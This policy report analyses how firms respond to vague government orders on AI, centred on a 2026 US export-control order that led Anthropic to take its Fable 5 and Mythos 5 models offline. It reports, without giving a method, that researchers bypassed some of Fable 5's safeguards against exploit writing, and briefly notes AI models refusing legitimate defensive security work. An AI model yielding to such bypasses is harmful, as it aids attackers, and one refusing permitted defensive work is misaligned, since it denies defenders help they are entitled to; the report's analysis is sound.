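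*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, followed about 8,200 users, of whom 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day normally averaged about 2.4%. In Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days, which is the drop in output of "around 50%" reported in the abstract. The paper found no clear effect over the following three working days.

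The result is fragile. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and no measure showed a clear change among users who hadn't listed an organisation. Only about 960 Italians in the sample had listed one, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared four working days before the block with four after it and found no significant change in overall output.

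The study found that users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom it counts as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. Users with older accounts closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), but the statistical evidence for that is weak.

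Losing ChatGPT seems to have helped the less experienced group for a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they could not easily spot, though they say it may instead have been a distraction. Account age is also a rough measure of skill, since a veteran programmer who joined GitHub in 2018 counts as less experienced.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of these programmers may never have used ChatGPT and that others may have bypassed the block. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, also stayed available throughout. The study therefore measures the effect of a few days without one chatbot, at a time when chatbots were much worse at programming. It is a poor guide to what a firm would lose today if it suddenly lost access to agents that do much of its programming.

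Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On Monday 3 April, the index of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, was 52 points higher in Italy than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the block. Over the working week, the average difference was about 21 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked use of Tor, a free network for anonymous browsing, because people who search for a VPN may not use one. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed, but use of its hidden entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%.

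Some Italians therefore probably got around OpenAI's block with VPNs, but the Garante still suspended its order on the agreed terms. If the Garante had treated each such case as a separate violation, OpenAI would have had a reason to close ChatGPT well beyond Italy.

### India's advisory of March 2024

India came close to issuing the kind of mandate that should cause over-compliance. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "unreliable" or still being tested. The ministry did not define "unreliable" or say how to apply for permission. It wanted platforms to comply immediately and report within 15 days. Every language model makes mistakes, so read literally, the advisory required permission for every chatbot in the country.

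ChatGPT and Google's Gemini stayed available in India that weekend, so vagueness and immediacy alone are not enough to cause blanket withdrawals. Company founders, including Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, complained in public. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, soon said that the permission rule was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked firms to label unreliable models instead.

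The low risk of punishment probably explains why firms did so little. The advisory warned of consequences under existing law, but many lawyers doubted that a ministry could create a licensing system by letter. Strict enforcement would also have meant acting against almost every provider at once. Two weeks is a short period in which to judge how firms responded, however, and some smaller firms may have quietly postponed a launch, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

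Google restricted Gemini during those two weeks, announcing on 12 March that it would decline many questions about India's coming general election. The advisory was probably not the main cause, because Google had already said in December 2023 that it would limit its chatbot's answers about elections, and it applied such limits in other countries that voted in 2024. The advisory may have affected the timing or strictness of the limits in India, since it also warned platforms not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. Google had another reason for caution, because an Indian minister had criticised the company in February over Gemini's answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

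### Training pauses and a lasting ban in Europe

When a regulator objected to the data X (formerly Twitter) used to train its associated chatbot, Grok, X stopped using that data but did not withdraw Grok from Europe. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, asked Ireland's High Court to stop the company from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

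Narrow compliance was easy for X because the regulator objected to only one use of one set of data, X could identify the accounts concerned, and Grok could run without further training on their posts. The case is good evidence that a firm won't withdraw a product just because a regulator takes it to court urgently, but weaker evidence about how firms respond to vague orders, because X knew what the regulator wanted.

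Meta's case involved more legal uncertainty, because European law left it unclear when a company could train models on people's public posts without asking each person first. In June 2024, after talks with the same regulator, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU. The regulator asked the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities for an opinion, and the board issued one in December. Meta then added clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards, and began training in May 2025.

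The pause covered every post in the plan, including any that Meta could have used lawfully, but the regulator had asked for a complete pause, so this was not clearly over-compliance. The pause also delayed a future use of data rather than removing a service people already relied on, so Meta could wait for guidance more easily than a firm with a popular model offline.

The Garante's January 2025 ban on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026. DeepSeek had told the authority that European law did not apply to it, and the Cross-Border Data Forum attributes its exclusion from the Italian market to its failure to engage with the rules. OpenAI had already shown that a firm could return to Italy after a Garante order by adding notices, objection forms and an age check. A small financial interest in Italy, or an unwillingness to accept European jurisdiction, therefore explains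 DeepSeek's long absence better than any vagueness in the order.

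## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order to Anthropic met most of the conditions under which theory predicts over-compliance. It took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. The company faced criminal penalties for serving people the order barred, but none for cutting off people it allowed. The order also covered Anthropic's newest and most capable models, so the company had a lot to lose by switching them off.

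### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, which can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software.

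Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides also quarrelled over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it first threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut the firm off without any such threat.

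Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy brought it up during a call with the White House about something else. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

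On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said officials spoke of a "national security threat" without giving details. People close to Anthropic also described the 90-minute deadline to Politico and Fortune, but all three outlets may have spoken to the same person. Government officials describe the day differently, and one told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them.

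In Axios's chronology, the 90-minute deadline applied to an earlier demand by telephone and expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the written order arrived. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. Anthropic let the telephone deadline pass. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials that day. He argued that the flaw was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

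The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The programmer Simon Willison still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. He set up a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic apparently kept serving all its users for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. It then switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

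### What the letter required

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a specific item or transaction. Commerce can send these letters privately and without consulting the public. It has often used them to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

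Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report). The restriction therefore covered everybody outside the United States, apparently including Americans abroad. It also covered foreign persons inside the country, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country.

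Under the definition of a foreign national given earlier, an engineer in California on a temporary work visa counted as foreign, while a neighbour with a green card did not. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Only citizens and permanent residents inside the United States were clearly free to keep using the models.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The quoted passage gives no amounts, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick invoked, allows fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach about $300,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If Commerce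 counted each foreign user as one violation, civil fines for 10,000 users could total about $3 billion.

Lutnick cited two legal powers:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22**, an export regulation, lets Commerce demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

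The powers fit the order poorly. A risk involving military intelligence in a few countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a dentist in Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

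### Is using a hosted model an export?

The bigger legal problem is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. Rozenshtein says Commerce might have been trying to control the model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of it at all.

The models' weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would affect the company's foreign engineers and hardly any customers. A more promising theory for Commerce is that the models' answers are technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Mayer Brown points out that it also did not identify which controlled items the models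 helped anyone to make.

The remaining possibility is that use of any kind counts as an export, but Commerce's export bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on Commerce's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

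Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, giving access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review is unconvinced, because export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Distillation is also a better reason to restrict bulk use than to stop one person from asking one question.

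Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. By the end of July it had dropped the case because access had returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026); the firm represented Legion). Because the order covered Legion's Canadian staff directly, the government would probably have found it harder to argue that Anthropic alone had caused the loss than it would have against a purely American customer.

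Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the order. They sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and requested answers by 26 June. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

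Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the export bureau, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce can therefore require a licence by letter with fewer internal checks than it applies to a licence application.

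### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls (Sacks's post, reported in Rozenshtein and Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

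Anthropic called the flaw narrow. On the night of the order, it said that officials had supplied only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. In its later tests, several weaker models did find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that code, so it somewhat understated what Fable 5 had done.

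Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and stood to benefit from this result. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who agreed that the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 other security experts and executives urged the Commerce Department to lift the controls. No government official has published a technical rebuttal, but one may exist, since officials may not want to publish a guide to defeating the safeguards.

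Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had let Amazon's researchers do, and found that they could have done it with a weaker model. Officials were more worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. One told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. If the same technique, or an improved one, exposed more of the underlying model, it would be little reassurance that a weaker model could match the first results. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

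Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a choice between two theories of control. The government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model that has a dangerous capability. Hoefer takes the second theory seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But almost every advanced model has some ability that an official could call dangerous, so the second theory could justify restricting most of them.

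Kessler's testimony adds less than it first seems to. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. The order came barely a day after Jassy's warning, although officials had already tested Fable 5 before its release and so weren't starting from nothing. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's findings don't obviously point to an emergency, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

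Officials may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed source, that officials suspected a group linked to China of having used Mythos. This suspicion would explain the reference to foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does. Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company.

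The claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is also hard to judge. A source close to Anthropic denies it. Politico reports that he asked for more information and promised nothing, and both sides may be describing that response. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could fairly call it a refusal, even if a chief executive who had seen no written evidence meant it as a request for time.

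### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Anthropic's posts contradict some aggregators, including Tech Jacks Solutions, that say access returned on 18 June. The four House members also wrote that day about the model's "continued unavailability".

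The first real change came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

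Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models by letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Ana Swanson saw the letter, which recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. As Spencer Fane's lawyers note, the letter did not define a breach or give the company a right to a hearing before Commerce acted.

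Anthropic described its part of the agreement in more detail. It had trained the stricter classifier discussed earlier. It promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to quickly report serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

Anthropic was still consulting the government about Mythos 5 after the formal restriction ended. In its post of 30 June, it said it was coordinating with officials before extending access to its other partners, at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to do so. The company may have promised this in the talks, or thought it unwise to surprise the government again. In September, Lutnick said he now trusted Anthropic and added, "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

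### Why Americans lost access too

Most people who lost Fable 5 lost it because the order covered them. Lutnick's letter barred access for people such as a shopkeeper in Lyon or a visiting student in Boston, so cutting them off was not over-compliance. The over-compliance was limited to cutting off citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. The order's breadth, one of the four possible causes of a blanket withdrawal, therefore explains much of the shutdown but not why those citizens and residents lost access.

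The best explanation for what happened to Americans on the first night is that Anthropic could not separate users in time. Neither a location block nor its existing identity check could pick out foreign nationals inside the United States, and with hundreds of millions of users, the company was almost certain to keep serving some people the order covered. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both report the company's explanation without disputing it, and there is no sign that Anthropic had a working nationality check it chose not to use.

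This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had it and could have let the American ones keep using it on condition that they barred their foreign staff from it. Arranging this on a Friday evening would have been very difficult, but two weeks might have been enough. In 18 days, Anthropic could probably also have started readmitting Fable 5 users who showed an American passport. It did not mention trying either measure in its posts.

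Anthropic probably kept the models offline because it expected the order to end soon. It called the dispute a "misunderstanding" on the first night, and on 18 June one of its executives said he was "very confident" that the models would return within days. Anthropic therefore had little reason to build a passport check for millions of people. Running a model that some of its own engineers could not legally access would also have been awkward. The lack of a passport check explains well why the shutdown began, but the expectation of a settlement better explains how long it lasted.

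The way access returned supports that view. Fable 5 came back for everybody after Lutnick changed his mind, whereas customers should have come back in batches, as Anthropic verified them, if a missing tool had been the only obstacle. Mythos 5 did return to a limited group first, but the government had approved the list, and its members' foreign employees could use the model too, so Anthropic still didn't need to check anyone's nationality.

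Fear of error is harder to assess because it depends on what the law required. If Lutnick's reading was correct, Anthropic was forbidden to serve a large group of people it could not identify, and even a firm with no fear of error would have switched the models off. But if the old advisory opinions were correct, customers were not receiving an export at all, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving nearly all of them, which would make almost the whole shutdown over-compliance. Anthropic had a respectable legal argument for keeping Fable 5 running, and the threat of prosecution is the obvious reason it did not act on that argument.

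Anthropic's conduct earlier that day supports this. Officials first demanded by telephone that it take the models down, and it argued and kept them running. They then sent a letter threatening criminal penalties, and it obeyed the same evening, although neither the technical facts nor its opinion of them had changed. Firms largely ignored India's 2024 advisory because they doubted it was binding, which also suggests how much a credible penalty matters. Fear of the penalty explains why Anthropic obeyed at all, but it does not show that the company was too frightened to use a narrow method it already had.

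There is little evidence of protest or bargaining. Anthropic criticised the order in public, but it left its other models running, met officials almost daily, accepted a partial return as soon as Lutnick offered one, and made most of the concessions. It had strong reasons to want the models back, because it was preparing a stock market listing and rivals were competing for its customers.

In the 1 p.m. call, officials reportedly asked for both models to be taken offline for everyone, but the letter covered only foreign persons and foreign destinations, probably because export law gave Commerce no power over Americans at home. Anthropic switched off both models completely, which was more than the letter required but roughly what officials had wanted. The episode is therefore weak evidence that firms go further than a government wishes.

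The order's vagueness had less effect on the shutdown than the commentary might suggest. Lutnick did not explain his concern in detail, but Anthropic had already seen the Amazon report and correctly guessed that it had caused his concern. A full explanation would not have helped the company identify its foreign users by nightfall. With two months' notice, Anthropic could have begun checking passports even without an explanation.

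The order's vagueness probably prolonged the shutdown. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but not what would persuade Commerce to grant one or lift the restriction. Anthropic had to find that out in talks, which stalled for a time over an impossible standard. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI received a list of measures and restored ChatGPT 17 days later. But ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in total, longer than Anthropic's 18 days, and Anthropic needed some of its time to train the new classifier. We therefore can't estimate from this comparison how much time clearer terms would have saved.

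### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began its return, OpenAI launched its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The request came from two White House offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz (2026)). About 20 partners had access at first. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune (2026)) and planned a general release in the following weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

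| | Order of 12 June | Return of Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Licence requirement with criminal penalties | Exemption from that requirement | Request |
| Time to prepare | None after the letter | Two weeks of talks | About a month of government previews |
| Who could have access | Citizens and permanent residents in the US | More than 100 listed US organisations, including their foreign staff | About 20 approved partners |
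| Existing users | The public for Fable 5, partners for Mythos 5 | None, since the model was offline | None of the general public |
| What the firm did | Switched off both models for everyone | Restored access for those on the list | Launched to those approved |

OpenAI had an easier task. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government approved specific customers, so OpenAI could grant access by account without determining anyone's nationality. Because the public did not yet have the model, OpenAI could limit the launch without taking access away from anyone.

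The result was less disruptive but at least as restrictive. On 26 June, more organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 than GPT-5.6, and an American programmer with no connection to the government could use neither GPT-5.6 nor Fable 5. OpenAI did not over-comply, because it did what officials had asked, but the request was so restrictive that most people still could not use GPT-5.6.

The two cases also influenced each other. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been cooperating with the government since before the order to Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI had not expected limits as severe as a list of about 20 customers, and it accepted them two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best models overnight. The order to Anthropic put some pressure on OpenAI to agree.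 Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward voluntarily.

These two cases show that a developer can restrict a powerful model to named customers when a government asks it to. The cases differed in notice, legal form, the kind of list, the stage of release and the company's relations with the White House, and two firms are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most to the different outcomes.

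The return of Mythos 5 is a slightly better comparison with the original order, because the company and the model were the same. When Lutnick replaced a rule about nationality with a list of organisations, Anthropic could comply by controlling access for each account, and it restored access for the listed organisations within four days. But Lutnick made that change only after two weeks of talks, when he had decided that the safeguards were good enough, so more had changed than the form of the rule.

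## Harm to defenders and other legitimate users

A defender is a person or firm that finds and fixes security flaws to protect systems. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 specifically for defenders, and programmers were using Fable 5 to write and repair code. Switching both models off therefore took tools from people who protect software as well as from anyone who might have attacked it. Defenders protested loudly in June, but they published almost no figures on what they had lost. AI models also refuse defensive work while they are switched on, a problem that is less visible but better measured.

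### Why defence and attack need the same skills

Before repairing a flaw, a defender has to find it and prove that it is real, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. She usually proves it by writing a "proof of concept", a short program that triggers the flaw. After fixing the flaw, she runs the program again to check that it no longer works. An attacker takes the same first two steps, then develops the proof of concept into a working attack. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says that Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept was what seemed to alarm the White House.

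Even the fix helps attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) tested this on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

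Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give a useful series of requests about one private collection of code. A user could ask a model to:

- look for syntax errors;
- look for common security vulnerabilities;
- look for vulnerabilities and write an exploit for each;
- do all that, then search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them.

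A firm can allow the first request and refuse the last with little harm to defenders. The other two are harder to decide, because a company checking its own program and a thief with a stolen copy would both make them. The user's stated purpose is not much help, since attackers can lie. They can also split an attack into many small requests that each look innocent.

A rule that stops a model from finding flaws will hurt both attackers and defenders, though not always equally. Checking that a fix doesn't break anything else is mostly defenders' work. Refusing to help choose victims, which mostly attackers need, harms defenders much less than withdrawing the model.

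### Earlier rules against hacking tools

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which took effect in August 2007, made it a crime to prepare for illegal access to data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose was to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was a year in prison. Nearly every tool for testing security can also help an intruder, and the text did not make clear how courts would determine a program's purpose.

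Some authors withdrew their work almost immediately. The lead developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, gave up the project. The hacker group Phenoelit took its tools offline, and the researcher Stefan Esser removed sample attack code from his published list of flaws in the programming language PHP. Prosecutors showed little interest in such cases, and declined to pursue a complaint that the magazine TecChannel filed against Germany's federal IT security office for linking to a password cracker.

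In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints against the law from the manager of a security-testing firm, a university teacher and a Linux user, because it thought none of them risked prosecution. The court read section 202c narrowly. A program is illegal only if someone wrote or altered it intending to commit these crimes and that intention is outwardly visible, not merely because an attacker could use it.

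On that reading, developers of ordinary testing tools had over-complied, but they could not be sure of this for almost two years. Their behaviour fits the decision rule described earlier. Many of the tools were free, so the developers earned little by keeping them online, and even a small risk of prison outweighed that.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, caused a similar problem. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for creating, delivering and commanding "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They were mainly trying to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But a researcher who explains to a foreign manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its product may also count as exporting that technology.

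In 2015 HP ran Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones and browsers for prize money and the manufacturers receive the details. HP withdrew from the contest planned for Tokyo that November, citing the difficulty of getting import and export licences in time. Yet it had held the contest that March in Canada, another Wassenaar member, and Trend Micro, which bought this part of HP's business, brought it back to Tokyo in October 2016, before the international rules changed. The controls evidently did not make the contest impossible. HP seems to have decided that working out how to comply with Japan's version of the rules by a fixed date was too much trouble or too risky.

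Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from export controls in December 2017, so that researchers could share technical details with people fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The US Commerce Department should have known this history, because its own export bureau had proposed strict rules on intrusion software in 2015, shelved them after security firms objected, and published a version with exemptions only in 2021. But the department's June 2026 order to Anthropic applied to every foreign person, including those fixing flaws.

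### The open letter and its critics

Two days after that order, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift it. The letter stayed open for more signatures. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June and roughly 100 by 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by 16 June. They included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and staff from Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom.

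They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. In their view, the bypass Amazon's researchers found only let users review code for flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".

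The signatories did not oppose all regulation. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026), they asked regulators to consult industry and academics, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly, allow time to fix problems, and restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

SC Media reports two criticisms of the letter from people in the same industry. Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos because Anthropic limited it to selected partners.

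Korman's first objection is a good one. If a free Chinese model can do the same security work, defenders lost little when Fable 5 disappeared. If Fable 5 is much better, an attacker who gets past its safeguards also gains something. The signatories could reply that the bypass exposed only a common ability, while Fable 5's real advantage was in long and difficult programming tasks. That reply is consistent, but it means defenders lost general programming help, and the letter is mostly about security work. The signatories also claimed there was no real risk, which they could not show because the government had not published its evidence.

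### What customers and allies reported

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now advises companies, said firms with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought the shutdown would leave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. She also warned that a blunt restriction could "slow patching, fracture teams, and push workarounds into less transparent channels".

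Her remark about teams concerns foreign employees, whom the order barred and on whom American technology and security companies depend heavily.

Most of the people Bloomberg Government quotes advise companies or sell security products. They were talking about what might happen, and none of them described a particular repair that had stalled. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought access should probably remain open for now but that a restriction might make sense for a more capable model.

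Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* gives more specific examples of how defenders used such models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in Firefox 150. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, tested Mythos on its own live code. The model combined several minor bugs into a more serious one and wrote proofs of concept to check whether attackers could exploit the bugs. These examples show that the models were valuable to defenders, but the work predates the shutdown, so they don't show how much defenders lost during it.

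The order also affected allied governments. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, objected that "now is the time allies are supposed to use it for cyber defence" (quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that weaker defences abroad would also endanger the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through foreign partners such as European banks. Alan Woodward, a British professor of cybersecurity, feared that customers would switch from American companies to Chinese ones.

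Of these harms, only those to American citizens and permanent residents resulted from over-compliance.

| Who lost access | What they lost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users abroad | The newest public Claude model, for 18 days | The order covered them |
| American users of Fable 5 | The same | Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users |
| American organisations with Mythos 5 | The newest model for defenders, for about two weeks or more | Anthropic withdrew it completely, although the order covered only their foreign staff |
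| Foreign organisations with Mythos 5 | The same, for at least 18 days | The order covered them |

### No measurement of slower patching

Nobody has published evidence that the 18 days slowed software repairs, and nobody has traced a breach to those 18 days. Harm may have gone unnoticed, because a flaw found 18 days late usually leaves no record of the delay, and a victim rarely knows whether a better model would have caught the flaw in time.

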